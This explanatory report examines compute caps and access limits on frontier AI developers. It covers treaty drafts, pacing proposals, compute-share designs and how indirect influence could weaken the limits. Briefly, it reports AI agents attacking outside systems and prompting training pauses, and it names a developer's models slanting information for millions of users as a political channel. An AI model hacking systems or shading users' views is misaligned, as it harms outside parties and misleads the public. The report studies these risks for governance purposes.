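# Compute caps and access limits on AI developers: how indirect political influence can weaken them, and how to prevent it

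## What compute caps, access limits and indirect influence are

A compute cap is a binding limit on how much computing a company may use to build artificial intelligence. "Compute" means the processing work that AI chips do, and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, use enormous amounts of it. Since at least 2023, researchers have proposed caps to hold the technology back until people know how to make it safe. Access limits are related measures that restrict which chips or cloud services a developer can obtain, or who may use its finished models.

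Compute caps and access limits restrict a technical input but not a company's other resources. A developer under a cap still has its revenue, its investors, its former employees in government and a product that officials may use every day. If it objects to the cap, it can try to get it changed, sometimes in ways that never appear in a lobbying register.

### Why compute is the thing to limit

Training a model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that the computer stores in a kind of scientific notation. FLOP measures the total amount of work, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled.

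Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second (close to the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 chip), would need about 46 days to do that much computation.

A developer also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but those are hard to count and easy to move. Pistillo and colleagues point out that no one can train a model without compute, that a developer can estimate the amount before a run starts, and that others can verify it afterwards. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable. Because a frontier run costs millions of dollars, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Frontier training also takes thousands of expensive,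 specialised chips, and production is concentrated enough that Scher and colleagues think inspectors could track new chips from the factory.

Compute is still only a proxy for danger. It misses some risks, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount of compute that a given capability requires. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want compute thresholds to be used to select models for closer scrutiny. A cap relies far more heavily on the threshold, because exceeding it is itself a violation.

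### Three kinds of limit

A compute cap can limit a single training run, measured in FLOP, or a type of work across all of a developer's chips, measured in chip-hours or as a percentage. The second kind requires distinguishing capabilities research (the training, experiments and data work that make models stronger) from external inference (running finished models for outside customers).

Limits on obtaining chips or cloud services restrict supply. The standard example is export controls, under which a government forbids sellers to ship certain chips to certain buyers without a licence. Such a rule need not mention training, and it may have little effect on a developer that already has its chips.

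An access limit restricts who may use a trained model, but not the training itself. For instance, it may exclude customers in some countries or anyone the developer has not vetted.

The kind of limit a government chooses determines who will come under pressure. Under a cap, the pressure falls on whoever measures the compute and rules on exceptions. Under an export control, it falls on the licensing office, and the firms with the most to gain from a generous licence include chip sellers, which might not train frontier models themselves.

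### From treaty drafts to the pacing debate

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, with Akash Wasil, 2023) sets out an early compute cap in legal form. States would prohibit the development and use, civilian or military, of any AI system above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems between that threshold and a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they were following safeguards such as outside audits. States would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expected to fall as algorithms improved.

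The draft also leaves a loophole by defining FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do much of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a lawyer could argue that little of a very large run counts. The US executive order of October 2023, which used compute only to trigger reporting, avoided this problem by counting any "integer or floating-point operations".

The threshold did not settle either. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a comparison of treaty proposals, includes Bilge's proposal to send all development above 10²³ FLOP to a joint international laboratory and ban it only above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 25 times the level at which Miotti's ban begins. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they chose a low figure for that reason. Their choice is defensible, but a threshold with so little scientific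 basis is easy to reopen.

Scher and colleagues' own proposal is the most complete of these plans. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic on the current path. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week at full speed to reach 10²² FLOP. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, because developers could otherwise use them to keep improving their models under the cap. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for these measures did not exist.

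In 2026 the argument moved from banning to pacing, which means deliberately controlling how fast frontier capabilities advance. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not propose a particular limit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, traced the letter to a series of incidents in which AI agents had attacked outside systems. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after one such incident, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, paused some of its own for several weeks. Both pauses were voluntary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that pacing had to be predictable and verifiable rather than ad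 hoc.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the letter, and in September he proposed his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Under the plan, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made such agreements difficult. Coordination with authoritarian governments would follow as far as possible. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should set its own pace at all, and noted that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

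The White House responded with a milder measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers: internal controls on models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the other three. None of them limits compute. Trump called the accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Team Human, a new public movement described by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, goes much further and demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

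On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The speed limit is a waiting period before a new model may help to build its successors, which makes it an access limit on the developer's own researchers. Amodei's figure for the law is 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, and has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the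 frontier*, thinks 14 days is so short that it is almost worthless. The promise also covers only the new model, so Anthropic can still use its older ones in the same research.

### The legal position in December 2026

No government has a compute cap in force. The compute thresholds written so far trigger duties but don't themselves forbid anything, and two of the best-known American ones are not in force. Pistillo and colleagues recount that President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on taking office in January 2025, and that California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have regulated models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's threshold became law in 2024.

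| Measure | What it limits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP (2023 and 2025 treaty drafts) | Compute | Proposed |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Use of a model | Proposed for US law |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a model | Voluntary, one company |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Neither compute nor access; covers controls and audits | Voluntary, six companies |
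| Compute threshold in the EU's AI Act | Nothing directly; triggers duties such as evaluations | Law |
| US export controls on AI chips | Access to chips | In force |
| MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills | Access to chips | Proposed |

The binding limits, then, are on access. Amodei wants Washington to keep its chip controls in place while it negotiates with China, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, includes the three chip bills among his remaining requests to Congress. Governments have also restricted access to some models, and companies and officials fought over both chips and models in 2025 and 2026. Predictions about how a compute cap would fare under political pressure have to draw on those disputes and on other industries.

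### Indirect influence, weakening and capture

If a government enacted a cap, it would bind the developer but not its owners, meaning the people or companies that control the developer or hold a large stake in it. The owners would have as much reason as the developer to want the cap removed. An owner may also run data centres, sell chips or employ thousands of people in an important constituency, and so get a hearing with officials that the developer could never get alone. Owners certainly watch these limits. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its 14-day wait, although one morning's prices don't show whether investors admired the wait or were relieved that it was short.

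Direct influence is the developer's own declared lobbying, in which registered lobbyists put positions to officials in its name. Indirect influence is pressure on policy by any other route. The developer may fund a think tank that attacks the cap, or its investors may speak to a minister. Its former staff may now be writing the rules. A defence ministry that depends on the developer's models may argue for the developer without being asked, and the models themselves may give millions of users a slanted account of the issue. Only some of this is deliberate, and much of it is legal. An observer who reads only the developer's lobbying filings will miss all of these routes.

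In this report, weakening a limit means any change that lets a developer do more than the original limit allowed. Repeal is the obvious form, but a regulator can also grant a waiver, redefine what counts, or stop enforcing the limit. A legislature can pass a weaker national law that overrides a stricter local one, which is why Mowshowitz and Amodei both oppose letting a US federal AI law broadly displace state laws.

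The least noticeable way to weaken a cap is to leave it unchanged as technology improves. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that trend continues, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1 at the start would allow an equally capable model after about fifteen months.

Loosening a limit can be legitimate. If a developer shows a regulator that a threshold covers harmless scientific models, and the regulator amends it, the limit still serves its purpose. The cap proposals also foresee the caps ending. Miotti, for example, would let an international agency lift the moratorium on compelling evidence that the agency could build the systems it covers safely. A good rule should be able to respond to such evidence. Weakening is a concern when it works against the limit's purpose, giving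 the developer more room when nobody has shown that the extra room is safe. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because almost everyone who wants a limit loosened will offer a public-interest reason. It helps to ask what evidence the official relied on, and whether a company with no friends in government would have got the same answer.

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. The term describes a pattern, so a single bad waiver does not establish it. Capture does not require bribery, because officials who hear mostly from one industry can sincerely come to share its view. Capture and weakening can each occur without the other. A budget cut can weaken a cap without any industry involvement, and an established developer might welcome a strict rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.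 Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's calls for regulation have drawn accusations of this kind.

In an invented example, a developer called Orrin is under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP per training run. Orrin complies, and its lobbyists never mention the cap. A fund that owns a fifth of Orrin is also paying for a large data centre in a region where the government badly needs jobs. One of the fund's partners tells the economy minister that the second half of the project makes no sense unless its main tenant, Orrin, can use the chips. The minister writes to the regulator, which can exempt runs "of national economic importance". Orrin receives a waiver for one run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, without anyone having asked whether the larger model would be safe. Nobody has broken a rule. Orrin's lobbying returns are accurate, and an inspector who checks its chips will find a run of four times the cap, covered by a valid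 waiver. But one of Orrin's owners has used indirect influence to weaken the limit.

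## What a cap takes from a developer and what it leaves

Proposals for slowing AI limit compute in five main ways: a ceiling on compute per training run, a maximum share of compute for capabilities research, a minimum share for external inference, a rule that only older models may assist AI research, and a limit on chip supply. Each takes something different from the developer, but all leave it in business with most of its customers, staff and contacts, and some might make it richer.

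### Five designs compared

A ceiling on the compute used in one training run stops a developer from building any model that would need more, as it did for Orrin, the invented developer. The developer can still carry out as many smaller runs as its chips allow, sell everything it has already built, and improve its products in ways the ceiling doesn't cover. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that companies were turning from ever larger pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of text) to inference-time reasoning, where a finished model does more computing on each question. Some of the best specialised systems for speech, images and scientific prediction also fit well within the computation limits proposed in the essay *Keep The Future Human*. Investors who expected a much larger model next year may value the developer's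 shares less, but this year's sales continue as before.

A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research applies to all of a developer's chips. The developer can use the chips it takes off that research to serve customers or do safety work, or it can leave them idle. How much it loses depends on what counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition that would include some harmless work to avoid missing work that speeds up AI development, but it still excludes narrow safety research and narrow product development. A team that adapts a finished model for a hospital or a ministry could probably keep its compute. The researchers building the next model would have far less compute to share, and some might leave.

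A minimum share for external inference works differently from a cap on internal use when customers are scarce. Suppose the minimum is 70% of the compute in use. A developer that keeps 70,000 chips busy with customers may use another 30,000 for everything else. If its customers need only 35,000, the allowance for everything else falls to 15,000. Because more customer use allows more research, the developer has a reason to cut its prices or even give service away, either of which would extend its public reach.

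The rule on older models comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how fast AI might advance. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggested in August 2026 that only models that finished training at least nine months earlier should take part in AI research. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would be a milder version. The developer keeps all its compute and can sell its newest model at once, so customers would use that model before the developer's own researchers could. The group projects that progress under this rule would be faster than under minimum compute shares at lower capability levels, and slower at higher ones. The rule is the least commercially damaging of the five, and would mainly hurt a developer whose investors are counting on AI that rapidly improves itself.

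A chip supply limit affects more of the business, because customers and researchers use the same chips. It also slows research in two ways. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of software task that an AI can complete as depending on compute and on algorithms, which are improved through experiments that also need compute. The model excludes the possibility that AI could keep improving its own software without more chips, which is the case that most worries many advocates of pacing. The developer keeps the chips it already has, though, and scarcity may raise the price it can charge for their use.

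The likely effects on the assets a developer could use in politics are these:

| Design | Revenue, customers and government contracts | Share value | Staff | Data and public reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on one training run | Little change at first | Falls if investors expected a larger model | Kept | Kept |
| Maximum share for capabilities research | Room to grow | More sales, slower progress | Some researchers may leave | Reach can grow |
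| Minimum share for external inference | Room to grow if demand exists | More sales, slower progress | Some researchers may leave | Reach grows; a ban on training with customer data may apply |
| Only older models in AI research | Unchanged | Falls if investors expected self-improving AI | Kept; human researchers matter more | Kept |
| Chip supply limit | Growth slows; prices may rise | Depends on the size of the existing fleet | Kept | Kept, but growth slows |

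### When compute moves from research to customers

The research cap has the most fully worked-out figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal published by the AI Futures Project in November, sets out how a developer might divide its compute before and after such a cap. The company would log every job on its chips, and an independent auditor would verify the totals. The percentages are illustrative and do not describe any particular company.

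| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers (monitors that check for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The small remainder is customer traffic that the developer later trains on. Larsen and Dean count it as capabilities work, which brings the capabilities total to about 66% before the cap and 20% after.

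If its fleet stayed the same size, the developer could serve about 2.7 times as much as before (51 divided by 19), with about 30% of its former research compute. But a percentage cap lets research compute grow with the fleet. If the fleet grew to 3.4 times its original size, 19% of it would equal the old research allocation, and the developer would have nine times its original capacity to serve customers.

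Serving 2.7 times as much would bring in less than 2.7 times the revenue. If customers are already waiting for capacity at the current price, the first extra chips will bring in good revenue. After that, the developer has to charge less to find more buyers, and every other capped developer will be doing the same with its spare chips. The change in revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, selling 2.7 times as much multiplies revenue by 2.7 to the power (1 − 1/*e*). With an elasticity of 2, revenue rises by about 64%. With an elasticity of 1, it does not change, and at 0.8 it falls by about a fifth, in which case the developer would do better to leave some of the chips idle.

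Other factors would affect how much the developer gains or loses. People on a flat monthly subscription would get faster answers and higher usage limits without paying more. Slower research would give customers fewer reasons to upgrade, and an uncapped foreign rival could attract them. But each model would stay current for longer, giving the developer more time to earn back what it spent on training.

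Anthropic's accounts show how little compute a developer needs to stay rich. The company took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of that compute went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. So less than $3 billion of compute supported more than $16 billion of revenue. A cap on research compute would leave that business intact, even if the company gained no new customers. One percent of that revenue is $163 million, which would pay for a great deal of political activity.

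The same filing also shows why Anthropic might spend that money on fighting a cap. The company has about $800 billion in chip contracts, according to Downing. If a cap left many of those chips without a profitable use, the contracts would become a burden, and getting the cap loosened could be worth far more than any lobbying campaign would cost. Shareholders could also lose out, because Anthropic has been boasting of a $30 trillion market for its products, as Karpf noted in September, and sales on that scale presumably require much more capable models than today's. Under a research cap, the developer's income could hold steady or rise while its owners lost much of their expected wealth. They would then have more reason to fight the cap and at least as much money to do it.

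The developer's other political resources could grow as well. Larsen and Dean's category of serving customers covers every ordinary use of a model, and a ministry would presumably count as a customer. A developer with a lot of spare capacity could offer government departments cheap and generous contracts, and the more work those departments moved onto its models, the harder it would be for them to stop using the models.

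The effect on staff is less clear. Researchers want compute, but some also choose an employer for its caution. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in a practice after a few candidates cited it. Mowshowitz suspects some candidates cite these practices mainly to show they would fit in.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap, slightly tighter than the one in their illustration, would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration that could follow once AI does most AI research) by about a year if it began in January 2027. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable regime. But during that year the developers could have more capacity to sell, more users and perhaps more money, and they would be arguing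 about whether that regime should ever start.

### Seventy per cent for customers, or fewer chips

The AI Futures Project's August proposal goes further than the November illustration. Developers would have to use at least 70% of their compute for external inference and 25% for transparent safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities research. Compared with the November starting figures, compute for customers would rise to about 3.7 times its old level, and research compute would fall to about a thirteenth of its old level. The group assumes that some of the safety research would also improve capabilities, by as much as using another 5% of compute for capabilities research would.

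"Transparent" means that the developer publishes its results and nearly all its code. The group chose this rule because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. If a developer used its safety allocation to make its models stronger, it would fund the work alone and then have to share the results with its competitors. Unlike the other designs, this one also takes away some of the developer's secrecy. The group would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement worked. It also wants developers to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data, though they would still hold the records of what their customers do.

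As a stopgap, the group suggests a pause in which the minimum for external inference rises to 100%. The developer still has its revenue during the pause. It might also generate a stock of training data before the pause begins, and its engineers could keep making models cheaper to run.

A full limit on chip supply reverses much of this. If the government froze a developer's fleet and did nothing else, the developer could still put 64% of its chips into capabilities research, and could even take chips away from customers to protect that research. But it would lose growth. Under the August plan, it can keep buying chips and use 70% of them to serve customers, so its income can grow for as long as demand does. With a frozen fleet, it can earn more only by raising prices, running its models more efficiently or moving chips out of research.

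A supply limit therefore does more to hold down a developer's political resources, but it creates more opponents. It directly hurts chip makers, data-centre builders and regions hoping for construction jobs, all of which lose nothing directly when a developer moves its existing chips from research to serving customers. The AI Futures Project mentions limiting supply, perhaps through the Defense Production Act, a US law that gives the president powers over private industry, but does not include it among its main recommendations. Its compute shares let companies keep earning, which should make the shares easier to pass but also leaves the companies with the means to campaign against them later.

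A government could also take compute for safety work from customers instead of from research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources in an economic model. Taking compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from research delays them and gives safety work more time. In the baseline case, a full-speed race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a plan that takes heavily from customers at the start reduces that chance to 51%. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. These figures depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can yet check, including how quickly safety research produces results. If the result holds, a regulator could gain nearly as much safety by cutting into the developer's sales and leaving its research programme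 intact. The developer would lose income, and millions of customers would notice the worse service and might complain to their representatives.

### Who gains from a cap

Most of these designs are what Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls input limits, which restrict the resources that go into AI development. Leicht separates them from safety gates, which are standards a developer must meet before going further, and from speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time. Leicht says input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but they also seem fairly easy to game.

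Caps that push developers towards serving customers are easy to agree to partly because some companies would give up little. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has suggested that Meta might move more of its compute from research to inference. Leicht remarks that cynics might see this as no great sacrifice, since Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. A developer that is behind in research but has a very large audience could do well under such a cap.

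Leicht also thinks pacing could protect the whole industry, because if AI moves so fast that politicians panic, they may shut down a company or two, or come close to nationalising the technology. On this view, a developer could support a moderate cap out of self-interest, as a form of insurance, without wanting to weaken it.

Critics suspect that the leading developers support a cap to protect their own position. Each spends billions on research largely because its rivals do. If all of them had to stop at the same point, they could sell more service without losing their place. A smaller company could no longer try to overtake them with one enormous training run. In most industries, competitors who agreed to hold back their products would risk an antitrust case. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) included the charge that AI companies wanted antitrust law suspended "so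 you can form a cartel". Critics whose case the newsletter A Moveable Feed summarises also say that the cost of reporting and testing would fall hardest on small firms and open-source projects. When employees of AI companies signed the July letter on pacing, the policy analyst Adam Thierer called it outrageous that the two leading American labs should seek constraints on the entire sector, as The AI Daily Brief reported. The signatories were employees rather than the labs, but Thierer's worry about who would benefit applies either way.

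This criticism applies to some designs more than others. Under a 70% minimum for external inference, a start-up with no customers has no research allowance, and a company with a hundred times another's sales is allowed to do a hundred times as much research. A supply limit that lets everyone keep their existing chips preserves the current ranking of developers. A cap that applied only to the largest fleets would avoid most of these problems.

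David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, has made the charge against Anthropic. In July 2026 he said that the company "doesn't want to have the competition", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). Sacks was objecting to labelling Chinese open-source models as products of intellectual property theft, which he argued would scare off the American start-ups that build on them. In October he turned to a safety bill that Anthropic had drafted, which treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the warning that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

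The October objection also applies to a compute cap, although neither of those disputes was about one. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers ever smaller companies, which is a reason to raise it. The better algorithms Miotti expected are a reason to lower it, so anyone who wants to raise or lower the threshold will have a respectable argument.

In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return, and argued that product liability should discipline AI rather than an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Karpf is just as suspicious of Anthropic but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and points out that Amodei was not worried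 enough to delay the company's share sale. Karpf thinks outside monitoring works only when backed by serious government penalties. Doubts about Anthropic's motives therefore don't settle whether a cap is a good idea.

The best reply to the incumbency argument is that a cap takes the most from the leading companies. A leading developer loses more than two-thirds of its research compute under a research cap, while a start-up below the threshold loses nothing. Followers also catch up quickly when leaders slow down. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US development halted. A company that wanted protection from competitors would be taking a serious risk by asking for a cap. The reply is weaker for domestic rivals, because a competitor large enough to fall under the same cap loses its chance to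 catch up by doing more research.

Competition at the frontier also has drawbacks. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn modelled firms racing to develop advanced AI. Their main finding is the title of a UChicago News article, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. If they are right, some loss of competition may be worth accepting, although customers would still bear it.

Anthropic's own requests are mixed evidence. An incumbent seeking shelter would normally want a single weak national law and protection from lawsuits. Amodei's opposition to overriding state laws does not fit that pattern, nor does the view that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. Amodei also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that the company sometimes does the right thing when it requires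 a sacrifice and sometimes does not.

The incumbency argument therefore fails as a case against caps in general, but it is a good case against a minimum for external inference that doesn't exempt small firms, and against a supply limit that allots chips by past purchases. A leading developer that profits from a cap may well defend it against repeal, but it would also have strong reasons to oppose an amendment that tightened the cap or let smaller rivals in.

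## Tracing influence through money, people and information

An investigator can best trace influence that never appears in a developer's own lobbying returns by starting from a decision about the cap and working backwards. Different officials set the cap, define what counts towards it, grant waivers, fund the inspectors and decide when to update the threshold. The investigator asks whom each official heard from before deciding, and then who employed, funded or owned those contacts.

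In the invented case of the developer Orrin, three records would be enough to trace the influence. The regulator's file on the waiver would contain the economy minister's letter, the minister's diary would list a meeting with a partner in the fund, and the share register would show the fund's stake in Orrin.

When a cap weakens because nobody updates it, influence is harder to trace, since there is no decision to work backwards from. The investigator has to find the official who should have updated the cap and ask who told them the update wasn't urgent.

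These are the main routes to look for:

| Route | Who acts | What changes hands | Trace | Decisions within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade associations | Association staff | Members' dues, a shared position | Returns and comments in the association's name | Wording and definitions |
| Funded research and advocacy | Academics, think tanks, campaigners | Grants, compute, advertising money | Funding statements, often incomplete | Whether to have a cap, and how high |
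| Investors and cloud partners | Funds, data-centre owners, chip sellers | Investment, or a threat to withhold it | Share registers, contracts, planning files | Waivers, repeal |
| Job moves | Officials and company staff | Salaries, shares, contacts, inside knowledge | Career histories, ethics filings | Drafting, exemptions, enforcement |
| Personal contact | Owners and chief executives | Attention, status, donations | Diaries and donation records, if any | Orders, vetoes, waivers |
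| Company information | Technical and policy staff | Data, test results, advice | The regulator's files, often confidential | Measurement, exceptions, updates |
| Election spending | Political committees and their donors | Advertising for or against candidates | Election filings | Who writes and votes on the law |

A developer's own models are a further channel, with different traces.

### Two studies of capture

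*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

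Agenda-setting, which is influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and companies' management of information in 9. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important at the time.

Most of the experts worried that industry would get rules that were too weak, or no rules. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, which is what critics of caps usually allege. One expert described industry attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. A compute cap would invite similar lobbying.

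Even so, most interviewees did not think that industry had captured US AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while the rules are still under debate. Their sample was small and not random, and the counts reflect what experts believed, not each method's actual effect. The interviews took place in early 2024, before AI investors set up their own election committees, so the low figure for donations is out of date.

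Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for traces of influence in the news instead. They listed 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Two researchers read each of 100 articles and marked the mechanisms they found. After settling their differences, they had 249 instances.

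The figure of 249 is not a count of captured policies, because evasion of the law, one of the two most common groups, includes breaches of copyright and privacy law that need not involve a policymaker. The coding also required a lot of judgement. Before the two readers of each article compared notes, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 articles and none of the same mechanisms in 35.

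The choice of articles also affected the results. Researchers had shared 25 of them in a private discussion forum, while the other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around major AI summits and negotiations. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

Interviewees could describe private dinners that no reporter attended, while the articles covered alleged lawbreaking that interviewees hardly raised. Neither set of counts can show which routes are most powerful, but together they make a good checklist of routes.

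### Associations, grants and investors

A trade association lets companies oppose a cap without being publicly named. Members pay dues, and the association presents a common position to officials. One expert told Wei and colleagues that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", because governments often defer to it. Others pointed out that the largest members may control what the association says, so the consensus may reflect the views of only a few firms. The public can usually trace the opposition only to the association.

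Associations seem particularly well equipped to argue about a rule's wording. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from trade associations and coalitions contained about 1.7 times as many citations as comments from individual businesses, and over three times as many citations of legal sources. The study suggests a division of labour, in which companies rely on informal sources while their associations supply legal and governmental ones. Such legal and governmental sources would help in a dispute over what counts as capabilities research.

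Funded research acts earlier, by shaping views on whether a cap is necessary and where the threshold should be. A developer can give a university money, data or time on its chips, and academics who study large models often have nowhere else to get the computing. A cap that moves chips out of the developer's own research could leave it with more computing to give away. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them, instead of paying anyone to change their mind. The resulting paper may be honest and correct, but officials will still hear its argument more often than they would have without the money. Funding statements are the main evidence of this influence, and they don't list the proposals the company declined to fund.

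Investors and cloud partners may have more to lose from a cap than the developer does. For example, other companies expect to receive income from Anthropic's $800 billion of chip contracts. A data-centre owner can tell a governor that a cap would leave a building empty, and a fund can make its next investment depend on a waiver. Share registers, contracts and planning applications show who has an interest, but these conversations may leave no record.

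This route has the least evidence. Wei and colleagues mention that industry investment in a legislator's district can work like a donation, but none of their interviewees discussed it. Birhane and colleagues have a category for economic coercion of governments, which they limited to explicit threats after two readers disagreed about a partnership between Mistral, a French AI company, and a German defence start-up. The fund partner's remark to the minister in Orrin's case might fall outside that definition, even though a polite description of a project's finances can put as much pressure as an explicit threat on a minister who needs the jobs.

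### Job moves and personal contact

When people move between government and industry, they take contacts and inside knowledge with them. The best-known AI case is Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a Mistral shareholder and adviser. Two of the experts independently told Wei and colleagues that O later lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. In this case, an investigator can identify the person, the financial interest and the request. But the Act still became law with a compute threshold, and only comparing successive drafts could show whether O weakened any provisions before it passed.

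Another interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left to become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. The second seat suggests that Microsoft had influence, but it doesn't show that any policy changed as a result.

Birhane and colleagues found ten high-profile cases of this sort in the articles they reviewed: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, a public official still owned part of a company while in office. That is a more direct conflict of interest than a past job, since the official may gain personally from a looser rule.

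Two of the experts thought job moves were not yet a major problem in 2024, but others expected them to become one after rules took effect, because companies would want to hire the people who had written the rules. A cap would create a small group of officials who would be valuable to developers because they know how the regulator measures compute and which arguments for an exception succeed.

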